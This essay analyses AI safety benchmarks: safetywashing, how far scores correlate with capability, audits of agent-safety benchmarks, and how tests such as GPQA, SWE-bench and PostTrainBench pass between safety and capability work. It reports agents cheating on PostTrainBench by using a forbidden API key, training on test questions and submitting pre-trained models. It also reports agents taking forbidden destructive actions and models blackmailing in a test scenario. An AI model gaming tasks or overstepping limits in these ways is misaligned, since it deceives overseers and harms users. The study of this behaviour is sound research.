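For benchmark X, the squared differences add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. X mostly ranks the models by capability. For benchmark Y, the squared differences add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3, and more capable models tend to do slightly worse.

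A correlation across only five models is unreliable, because even if safety and capability rankings were unrelated, it would be 0.8 or higher by chance one time in 15. With 26 independent models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation beyond ±0.39 only about 5% of the time. But eight of the 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5, so the sample provides less evidence than 26 independent models would.

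Ren and colleagues also correlated safety scores with the amount of computation used to train each model, where they could find or estimate it, and usually got similar results. Among base models, capability scores had a 96.5% correlation with training computation, so "more capable" in this study largely means "trained with more computation".

### Which benchmarks track capability

Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages and call anything below 40% low. For comparison, they note that the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%, and that pairs of capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% across the chat models. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

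| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Material for overseeing very capable models | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Material for overseeing very capable models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Knowledge of ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Coping with deliberately tricky text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 81.2% |
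| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Fair decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Keeping to rules under attack | RuLES Red Team | 16.1% |
| Resisting computer-generated jailbreaks | GCG | −28.4% |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
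| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP biosecurity | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated highly with general capability. Descriptions of a safety area were a poor guide to which benchmarks these were. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both count as tests of adversarial robustness, but their correlations are far apart. Adding attacks to an existing test didn't necessarily lower its correlation. A set of ordinary language tasks had a correlation of 61.7%, and a version with adversarial changes to the wording had 65.5%.

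The 67.5% yardstick is somewhat low. It is the average correlation between pairs of individual benchmarks, whereas the study compares each safety benchmark with a less noisy score built from twelve capability benchmarks. Those twelve have an average correlation of about 83% with the score, but this figure is too high for a fair comparison because each of them helps determine the score. The right yardstick therefore lies somewhere between the two. MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 conversational questions, falls within this range at 78.7%. Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers, falls below it at 62.1%, but so does MATH, one of the twelve capability benchmarks, at 61.5%.

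Tests of rule-following matter most for agents. Scores on IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as a word count, had a 57.8% correlation with general capability. RuLES gives a model rules to follow in 14 text scenarios. The correlation was 41.6% on its basic tests, 23.5% when users made unrelated requests, and 16.1% when they tried to trick the model into breaking a rule. Capability seems to help a model follow easy instructions much more than it helps the model keep to a rule that a user is trying to make it break.

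Calibration shows most clearly how a scoring rule can bring capability into a safety measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, for which lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct, the score has two parts:

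Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term, which falls as accuracy rises above 50%. A model that always reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09. Ren and colleagues found that across chat models answering MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The correlation fell to 20.1% when they measured calibration error alone.

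### Audits of agent benchmarks in 2026

Most of the benchmarks in the 2024 study test what a model writes rather than what it does with tools. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks for agent behaviour. It also compares how 12 models rank on four of them, using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when the rankings are identical. W was 0.10, and four unrelated rankings would average about 0.25, so there was no sign of agreement.

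Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 report only safety, not whether the agent did useful work. Li and colleagues think this makes safetywashing easier. An agent that refuses every request, or is too weak to carry out a harmful one, can get an excellent score. The combined score in IBM's ST-WebAgentBench has the opposite problem, since agents can also raise it by completing more tasks. Only 12 of the 40 report safety and usefulness separately, which avoids both problems.

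Wang, Han and colleagues published a larger audit of four agent-safety benchmarks, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, in July 2026, using up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They asked whether a developer choosing a model could use one benchmark's score in place of another's. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent hides instructions in the output of an agent's tools and measures how often the agent follows them. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. Only five models completed the fourth benchmark, AgentDojo, too few for a useful comparison.

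Eighteen models had results on all of the other three benchmarks, which ranked them very differently. Here are four of those models, with 1 as the safest possible score:

| Model | R-Judge: harmless records labelled safe | InjecAgent: hidden instructions resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
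| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the worst at recognising harmless records. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so lack of skill may explain part of its good result. Its InjecAgent score is also uncertain, because only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid. The share of attacks it resisted would be 12% if every invalid output counted as a successful attack and 74% if every one counted as safe.

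These benchmarks test different behaviours, so disagreement between them doesn't make any of them invalid. But because they disagree, a company shouldn't call a model "safe" based on only one of them, and a company free to choose its benchmark could make most models look good.

#### A high score for always answering "unsafe"

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

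F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a program labels every record unsafe without reading it. It catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the share of records that are unsafe, *p*, so its F1 score is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so *p* is 0.527 and the F1 score is 0.690.

Always answering "unsafe" would score higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. The model best at recognising harmless records, o3-mini, scored only 0.702. This weakness would be worse on a less balanced benchmark, since always answering "unsafe" would score 0.947 if 90% of the records were unsafe.

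Wang and colleagues acknowledge that statisticians have long known F1 behaves this way. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the same program 0.5, the same score as guessing.

#### Correlations that changed with the metric and the models

Whether R-Judge looks like a capability benchmark by the 2024 standards also depends on how researchers score the answers. For the same answers from the same models, balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores and F1 had a correlation of 0.76, but the share of harmless records labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16.

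The choice of models mattered just as much. The 0.16 comes from 20 models, but among the first nine that Wang and colleagues tested, the figure was 0.85. They also saw an apparent trade-off in an early set of seven models, where those better at recognising harmless records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had correlations of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Even with all 18, leaving out one developer's models could move the correlation to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39.

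Capability explained little of how the models behaved in two other safety tests. One put them in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones behaved somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but this weakened to −0.16 in a larger set of 40. Mistral-Large blackmailed or leaked in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. The other test measured resistance to jailbreaks, which had a correlation with capability of 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. Models with similar exam scores could differ greatly in safety, which suggests that training choices matter. This remains uncertain, because the audit's exam questions don't measure skill with tools.

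AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks after adjustment for capability. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so the correlation shows that their results are consistent for that behaviour, but not that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

The agent audits suggest that agent-safety benchmarks measure several different things rather than all measuring the same general capability, so the 2024 result doesn't simply extend to them. Some common scoring methods, however, make the scores partly reflect capability again. Wang and colleagues ran each model only once on each benchmark and planned later stages after seeing earlier results, so the exact correlations are less reliable than the finding that the rankings disagree.

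### What a correlation can show

A high correlation between safety benchmark scores and general capability shows that someone could present capability progress as safety progress, but not that anyone has. Ren and colleagues suggest three ways this happens, though they didn't measure how common any of them are: people assume that a safety team's work is safety work, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work to suit funders.

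One example of misuse involves BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. Some of its questions supply enough information to answer them. These were meant as a comparison for the ambiguous questions, which test for bias, and scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on them as a safety measure. BBQ's creators had made the purpose of these questions clear, but that didn't prevent the mistake.

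#### Important properties can improve with scale

A property can matter a great deal and still improve as models become more capable, as truthfulness does. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) accept that some safety properties improve in this way. They recommend that safety researchers leave these to capability researchers, because the problems will shrink as models improve, and concentrate on the problems that will remain.

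This advice is reasonable for a small field, but it depends on the trend continuing and on the improvement arriving in time. A more truthful future model does little for a hospital using today's model. The trend can also change. Truthfulness seemed less closely tied to scale in weaker models, according to adamk and colleagues, who expect sycophancy to follow the same course. If they are right, sycophancy's strongly negative correlation in 2024 may be a poor guide to whether the problem will last.

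A reader of the post pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so a high correlation may partly reflect successful safety research. Adam Khoja, the co-author who posts as adamk, agreed that the correlations don't reveal a causal or permanent link, and suggested calculating them only among models trained in similar ways. Khoja wants safety researchers to find training methods that make safety improve along with capability. If they succeed and every developer adopts the method, the benchmark's correlation will rise, and someone who sees only the correlation might dismiss the achievement as safetywashing.

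TruthfulQA's correlation with general capability was 69.7% among base models, which had no chat or safety training, so such training can't fully explain the link. For resistance to human-written jailbreaks, the correlation was −79.2% among base models and −31.4% among chat models. Stronger base models may simply be better at doing what a harmful prompt asks, and later training may have weakened this tendency. The two groups don't contain exactly the same models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

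#### Low correlations can come from bad benchmarks

Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation with general capability isn't proof of a safety benchmark's quality. A benchmark that assigned scores at random would have a correlation near zero. Measurement error also makes a real correlation harder to spot. As a rough guide, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the benchmark's reliability, the share of variation in its scores that isn't noise. If the true correlation is 80% and the benchmark's reliability is 0.25, the observed correlation will be about 40%, even with a perfect measure of capability. Shorter tests are usually less reliable, so researchers could make a benchmark look independent of capability by making it too short.

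A reliable benchmark may also fail to measure harm. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks in their review relied mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passed or failed, and only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms. They also multiplied a model's failure rate on each type of request by how often people make that request in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, but requests for sexual content were more than 100 times as common in real conversations. By their formula, about one conversation query in 90,000 would be an unrefused self-harm request, compared with one in 110 for sexual content. (Their published table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.) Neither a model's rank on the benchmark nor the benchmark's correlation with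 capability reflects this difference.

Negative correlations also need careful interpretation. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and Ren and colleagues reversed its score so that less knowledge counts as safer. More capable models know more, so a strongly negative correlation with capability is almost guaranteed. A developer can't use such a benchmark to present a stronger model as safer, but could use it to present a weak model as safe when that model only lacks knowledge.

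#### Targeted methods can still raise a correlated score

The correlation is calculated across different models, whereas a paper on a new safety method usually compares one model with and without the method. Even MT-Bench's 78.7% correlation leaves about 38% of the variation in the models' ranks unexplained. A method could make a model more truthful without making it better at anything else, and TruthfulQA might detect the improvement despite its high correlation with general capability. The Brier score also works reasonably well for comparing calibration methods on a single model.

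Ren and colleagues reply that researchers often stop holding the model constant. Early work on how image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures used measures that adjusted for general accuracy, but later work did not. Researchers who study how to detect unfamiliar inputs still hold the model constant. Ren and colleagues would prefer benchmarks designed to remove the influence of capability, as calibration error is, so that researchers don't have to remember to control for it. This is good advice for designing new benchmarks, but it isn't a reason to reject a careful experiment on an old one.

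The size of the change in scores matters too. Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, so it would be 100% if scores rose steadily from 60 for the weakest model to 63 for the strongest. A safety method that added 15 points would still stand out, and a developer could hardly claim much credit for the three points that came from capability. A commenter known as nostalgebraist made a similar point and suggested reporting both the correlation and how much scores vary between models. Khoja largely agreed and conceded that the paper should have explained this more fully.

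#### Results depend on which models are in the sample

The reader who raised the problem of safety training also warned that researchers could lower a correlation by including more models with strong safeguards. Khoja accepted that the results depend on the choice of models and called the correlations a practical starting point. The 2026 audit strengthens this objection, since one of its correlations fell from 0.85 to 0.16 as the sample grew from nine models to 20. All the models in the 2024 study are more than two years old, and its main analysis left out closed models such as GPT-4o, so its percentages may not apply to the frontier models of 2026.

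Khoja was also asked why the study used principal component analysis instead of a simple average of the capability benchmarks. Khoja answered that principal component analysis gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well, but expected an average to produce much the same results. This choice probably matters far less than the choice of models.

The argument also doesn't apply to every benchmark. Some tests, such as those of hacking ability, exist to detect whether a model has reached a dangerous level of skill, so their scores ought to track capability. Nobody is supposed to train a model to do better on them. adamk and colleagues call these diagnostic benchmarks and limit their criticism to benchmarks where researchers try to raise scores.

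### When safety researchers compete on scores

Competing on benchmarks makes sense for capability researchers because a higher score on a programming test usually means a better programming model, and a single number lets hundreds of teams compare their work. Yu and colleagues point out that this reasoning doesn't apply to safety, because a newer model can be better at every task and more dangerous for that reason. When safety researchers adopt public rankings and headline scores, they give themselves a reason to use the strongest available model, regardless of what their method contributes.

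The research problem may then change without anyone deciding to change it. Scalable oversight began as the question of how people can supervise models that know more than they do. Its researchers needed questions too hard for most people, so they used tests such as GPQA and QuALITY, on which more capable models do better. Ren and colleagues argue that much of the resulting work just improves models' answers, and that "scalable oversight" increasingly refers to improving math performance by giving models feedback on each step. If so, shared scoring habits turned a safety topic into capability research, which led to safetywashing and perhaps some capability acceleration. But they cite only two papers as examples and do not quantify how scalable oversight papers changed over time.

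A researcher with a new method for making agents follow rules can easily check whether it adds anything beyond general capability by also testing it on a stronger model. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 40% of its completed tasks without the method and 25% with it. A stronger model might also reach 25% without the method, so the first comparison isn't enough. If the method lowers the stronger model's rate to 15%, it adds something that greater capability doesn't. If the rate stays at 25%, the next generation of models will probably make the method unnecessary. The researcher should also report task completion separately and include a trivial baseline, such as an agent that refuses everything. Requiring authors to report a capabilities correlation, as Ren and colleagues recommend, would add some information, but the 2026 audit suggests that a correlation based on fewer than ten models could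 mislead more than it helps.

Choosing research problems by how closely their benchmarks correlate with general capability would work only for problems that already have benchmarks. Ren and colleagues left out research on models' internal workings, hidden backdoors and anomaly detection because these areas lacked established benchmarks. Agent research has similar gaps. Li and colleagues found no benchmark devoted mainly to reliability, although speakers at FAR.AI's Seoul meeting considered it a central problem. They also found that 34 of the 40 benchmarks they examined run agents in simplified test environments.

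When an agent's record of a long task outgrows the model's memory, the software routinely replaces it with a summary, which may leave out an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues report real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions their users had forbidden, but none of the 40 benchmarks tests for this failure. Engineers who run agents for hours at a time are likely to notice it before safety researchers who rely on existing benchmarks, so the two groups have a practical reason to talk.

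## Benchmarks that pass from one group to the other

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) was built to measure how well agents can do AI research, an ability that worries safety researchers and that developers want. It gave agents ten hours to train a small language model and an OpenAI access key that they could use for scoring but not for making training data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max acknowledged the ban after about two and a half hours, but after repeated failures it used the key for that purpose at around the seventh hour. It had probably lost the instruction during the long task. Both groups have also used several other well-known tests, often in ways their makers did not plan.

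### How a warning becomes a target

A benchmark typically changes role in stages. A group writes tasks and a scoring rule, tests existing models on them and publishes the results. Developers then report their scores when they launch a model, and rivals try to beat those scores. Finally, teams train models to do better on the benchmark.

Measuring a model only reveals an ability it already has, although a striking result may attract investment. But reporting scores at launch gives developers a reason to work on whatever the test measures. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 studies of benchmarking by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on one test, ARC-AGI.

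The last stage can speed up capability progress directly, depending on how teams train. If a model learns the test's own answers, its score rises without much gain in ability, and the test stops working as a warning. If it trains on similar tasks, it may become more capable. This training works best when a computer can mark the answers, because reinforcement learning can use the mark as a reward. Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued at the Seoul workshop that models trained this way pursue goals that are easy to score at the expense of goals people care about (*Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*). A test with automatic marking and low starting scores is convenient both for tracking danger and as a target for capability training.

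### From safety researchers to developers

GPQA, released in 2023, contains 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, even with more than half an hour of web access on average. This gap makes the questions useful for oversight research, since non-experts can act as the supervisors and experts can supply the right answers. Ren and colleagues quote the GPQA paper, which said the benchmark's difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

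Developers soon used GPQA to advertise their models. Anthropic included it in the launch results for Claude 3 in March 2024. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 especially hard questions. Google reported 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company tests models, now lists GPQA Diamond as a legacy evaluation.

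GPQA still serves its original purpose when models score highly, because oversight experiments need models that know more than their judges. It seems to have given large developers little they lacked, since they could pay scientists to write difficult questions. Its main effect was probably to make progress visible.

*Humanity's Last Exam* was a capability test from the start, although a safety organisation helped to lead it. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) worked at the Center for AI Safety and at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers. Leading models already scored over 90% on older exams, so the researchers wanted to give scientists and policymakers a common reference point. They offered a $500,000 prize fund and attracted questions from nearly 1,000 experts. They tested each question on several leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. About 13,000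 questions remained, which human reviewers helped reduce to 2,500.

This filter guaranteed low scores at first. OpenAI's o1 got 8.0%, and Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2 with tools, which the models in the original study did not have. Artificial Analysis has moved the exam to its legacy list too, and now uses a refined 1,000-question version, HLE-Diamond. Its *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had already scored 68% on that version.

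Ren, Khoja and Hendrycks helped write both *Humanity's Last Exam* and the 2024 study of safetywashing, which criticised safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability. The two projects are compatible, because Phan and colleagues described the exam as a measure of capability and didn't claim that a higher score meant a safer model. They also kept a private set of questions to detect models that had merely memorised the public ones. But the exam still gave developers a new capability score to improve. Hendrycks had done this before as first author of MMLU and MATH, two of the most widely used capability benchmarks. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also worked on both.

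METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, measures how long a task an agent can complete. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR finds this by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures, which has roughly this form:

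chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs, *h* is the agent's horizon, and *β* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 1, the agent has an even chance of completing a 12-hour task and a one-in-three chance of completing a 24-hour task. The horizon measures how difficult the work is, not how long the agent spends on it.

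*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post by a METR researcher, put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to tell the best models apart. METR (2026) also found that its results increasingly depended on how it analysed them. Fixing one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

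*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes an update METR released in November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

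Developers have adopted METR's measure too. OpenAI included a METR estimate in its 2025 safety report on GPT-5. A time horizon is harder to train towards than a fixed exam because it summarises performance on many tasks. The obvious way to raise it is to make agents better at long software projects, which developers already want to do. If METR's chart speeds up progress, it probably does so mainly by attracting attention and money, but nobody seems to have measured that effect.

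### From capability research to safety teams

SWE-bench began as a capability benchmark in 2023. An agent receives a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI adopted it to track how well models could act autonomously, a risk category in the company's policy on catastrophic risks (the Preparedness Framework).

OpenAI worried that SWE-bench made models look less capable, and so less dangerous, than they were. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers checked 1,699 of the benchmark's problems. They discarded 68.3%, mostly because the description was too vague or the tests could reject correct solutions. OpenAI selected 500 of the remaining problems for the new version. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one.

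OpenAI's changes made the test more useful as a warning, but also as a target for developers, who began to report SWE-bench Verified scores at most major launches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI also re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. A model that solved every other problem in the benchmark would score about 84%.

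Every leading model that OpenAI checked could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those 31 account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in six months. OpenAI stopped reporting results on *SWE-bench Verified* and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The research group Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its website.

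OpenAI's safety work may have sped up coding research slightly by giving developers a more accurate score, but developers were already competing on the original benchmark, where the best agent had reached 20%. The task format probably helped them more than the 500 selected problems did, because a developer can turn other projects' problem reports and tests into training exercises.

The evidence for grounding is better. OpenAI's safety evaluators adopted problems that programmers had faced, inspected them, and found most unsuitable for judging risk. They also learned from the public rankings that a model's score depends greatly on the software around it. GPT-4's scores on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, so OpenAI concluded that it should keep testing models as outside developers improved their tools.

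Other safety researchers have also taken up capability testing. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 183 entries under evaluations, 52 of them on general intelligence, capabilities or autonomy. Much the same OpenAI team that produced SWE-bench Verified built MLE-bench from 75 competitions on Kaggle, a site where data scientists compete for prizes. According to Rank and colleagues, later agent systems reached medal level in up to 47% of those competitions.

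### FrontierMath and private access

A benchmark can also give one developer a target that its rivals lack. In November 2024, Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. OpenAI had paid for its creation, but Epoch AI disclosed this only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Previous models had scored no more than about 2%.

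In January 2025 a LessWrong user called Meemi objected that Epoch AI hadn't properly told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about the funding. This mattered because someone who feared rapid AI progress might have refused to help a leading developer. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organization had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch, and it should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI was also holding back a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

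Problems withheld in this way can show whether a model has memorised answers. But a developer could still use them to choose among training methods, by testing a model trained with each method and keeping the method that gives the best score. An agreement not to train on the problems wouldn't necessarily rule this out. There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this. Exclusive access also makes a test less useful as a warning, because outsiders may learn of a jump in ability only when the developer announces it.

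### PostTrainBench

Post-training turns a model that only continues text into a useful assistant. In PostTrainBench, an agent is given one of four small models to post-train for one of seven target benchmarks, along with a powerful graphics processor, web access and ten hours. It can use any method, but it may not train on the target benchmark's test questions or submit a different model.

Maksym Andriushchenko, who had earlier led work on the AgentHarm safety benchmark, presented PostTrainBench in Seoul as a way to track the danger of autonomous AI research. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all name such research in their safety frameworks, because AI systems that improve AI systems could lead to a loss of control. The project received money from both the safety and capability sides. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, supported some of the authors, and Thoughtful, which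 employed two of them during the work, backed it as a benchmark for "the post-training research community".

The seven targets are mostly ordinary capability tests, and one is GPQA. The overall score gives more weight to benchmarks on which professional post-training achieves smaller gains:

weight of benchmark *i* ∝ 1 ÷ (score after professional training − score before training)

GPQA therefore accounts for 22% of the total. It was made for research on supervising AI, and agents now try to raise scores on it as part of a test of whether AI can build AI.

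In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers had trained. The result is less impressive than it looks, partly because about a quarter of the gain came from GPQA, where the average rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, roughly what random guessing would achieve. The untrained models had scored below chance because they often failed to answer in the required format. Showing them a few worked examples, without any training, raised their overall score to 18.1%. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions, but thought further progress would require better methods.

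#### Why the benchmark needs a judge

A second AI agent reads the code from each run and looks for forbidden data or models. If it finds any, the run gets the untrained model's score. In one set of runs, the second agent flagged 23 cases of forbidden training data across five agents. One agent loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times. Opus 4.6 copied programming problems and changed the function names, which hid the copying. In a separate case, Kimi K2.5 gave up on training and submitted a model that the developer had already trained.

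Opus 4.6 had the highest score and the most flags for cheating, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that cheating increases with capability, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. It is safer to conclude that scores would be misleading without a judge. The judge used here may still miss cheating or report it wrongly, and its published instructions don't mention misuse of the access key, so it might not have penalised the violation by GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

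#### Did publication give developers a target?

Within eight months, researchers had published at least seven systems that they tested on PostTrainBench. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes one that plans and runs training experiments. Most of the others gave agents better instructions or software. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the agents themselves, in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*. Their team, from ByteDance and three universities, says its wider aim is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build and improve AI systems.

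They collected 281 practice tasks, had leading models attempt them, and trained two open models on the best attempts. The larger model's PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above the 27.8% that GPT-5.5 achieved in the same setup. The tasks came from research papers and from Inspect, an evaluation framework that METR (2026) credits to the UK's AI Security Institute. About 41 of them concerned safety. Public tools for checking models thus helped teach agents to train models, although some of that practice might also help agents make models safer.

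The published benchmark gave Gao and colleagues datasets as well as a score. For their evaluation, they downloaded datasets that the benchmark's makers had listed and others that agents had used, according to the published records of their runs. This is fairly direct evidence that publication helped a group at ByteDance, a large developer, that was trying to automate AI research.

It is weaker evidence that publishing the benchmark sped up the field as a whole. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.9% and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, scored 16.4%, though both came out before the PostTrainBench paper. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the general-purpose DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reached 36.4% without their special training. Ordinary progress was therefore raising scores anyway. Frontier companies must also already compare training methods internally, so the public benchmark probably helped smaller companies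 and universities more.

### The argument over whether evaluations accelerate development

People who worry about acceleration can point to the systems built around PostTrainBench and to how carefully developers control what outsiders may publish. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied, with Anthropic's permission, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did this to protect confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

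This supports a narrower concern than it seems to. Anthropic was protecting information about its own work, which could reveal successful methods to rivals, and it also had a commercial reason for secrecy. Publishing a test usually reveals much less, unless it comes with detailed records of successful runs, as PostTrainBench does.

The opposing argument is that developers already have private tests, so public ones mainly inform everyone else. OpenAI, for example, reported results on PostTrainBench-Lite, its own shorter version of PostTrainBench, in the safety report for GPT-5.6. After the problems with SWE-bench Verified, it also said it would invest in privately written benchmarks. If outsiders stopped publishing tests, OpenAI could still measure its models, but governments and independent researchers would depend more on what it chose to disclose.

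Paul Christiano made a broader case for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), when he led the organisation from which METR later separated. He argued that better public understanding of what models can do reduces risk, even if it also attracts investment. He thought holding back progress on agents could lead to a faster jump later, when people would be less prepared. This argument is less convincing to someone who thinks delay gives safety researchers valuable time.

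At Seoul, Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI warned that automated research could bring new capabilities faster than safety research and policy could adapt to them, and leave fewer people able to notice mistakes or sabotage. He did not claim this would happen, because outsiders don't know how much research the companies have automated. He asked researchers to build measures of whether safety work is keeping pace.

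Publishing a test is easiest to justify when it measures abilities that frontier companies already measure privately and that outsiders can't otherwise see. It is harder to justify when the test comes with ready-made training material or when its most likely users lack good tests of their own. Keeping the tasks private and publishing only scores reduces the risk from training material, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test. Rank and colleagues plan harder versions of PostTrainBench, which will keep it useful both as a warning about what agents can do and as a target for people trying to improve them. They are also interested in asking agents to plant hidden flaws in the models they train or to evade oversight, to learn how well agents can do this and whether anyone can catch them.

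## Methods that serve both safety and capability

Some methods that companies now use to build chatbots began as safety research. The best-documented example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide that encourages capability researchers to work on alignment, calls it the most prominent case of alignment work that also improves capability. Critics see the same history as evidence that safety researchers helped start a commercial race.

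### How RLHF works

The version that OpenAI developed for language models has three steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each request, and people say which they prefer. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The first model answers many more requests and the reward model scores the answers. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the first model so that it becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers.

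The usual formula for step 2 turns the difference between two scores into a prediction:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. In step 3, the algorithm tries to maximise the score minus a penalty:

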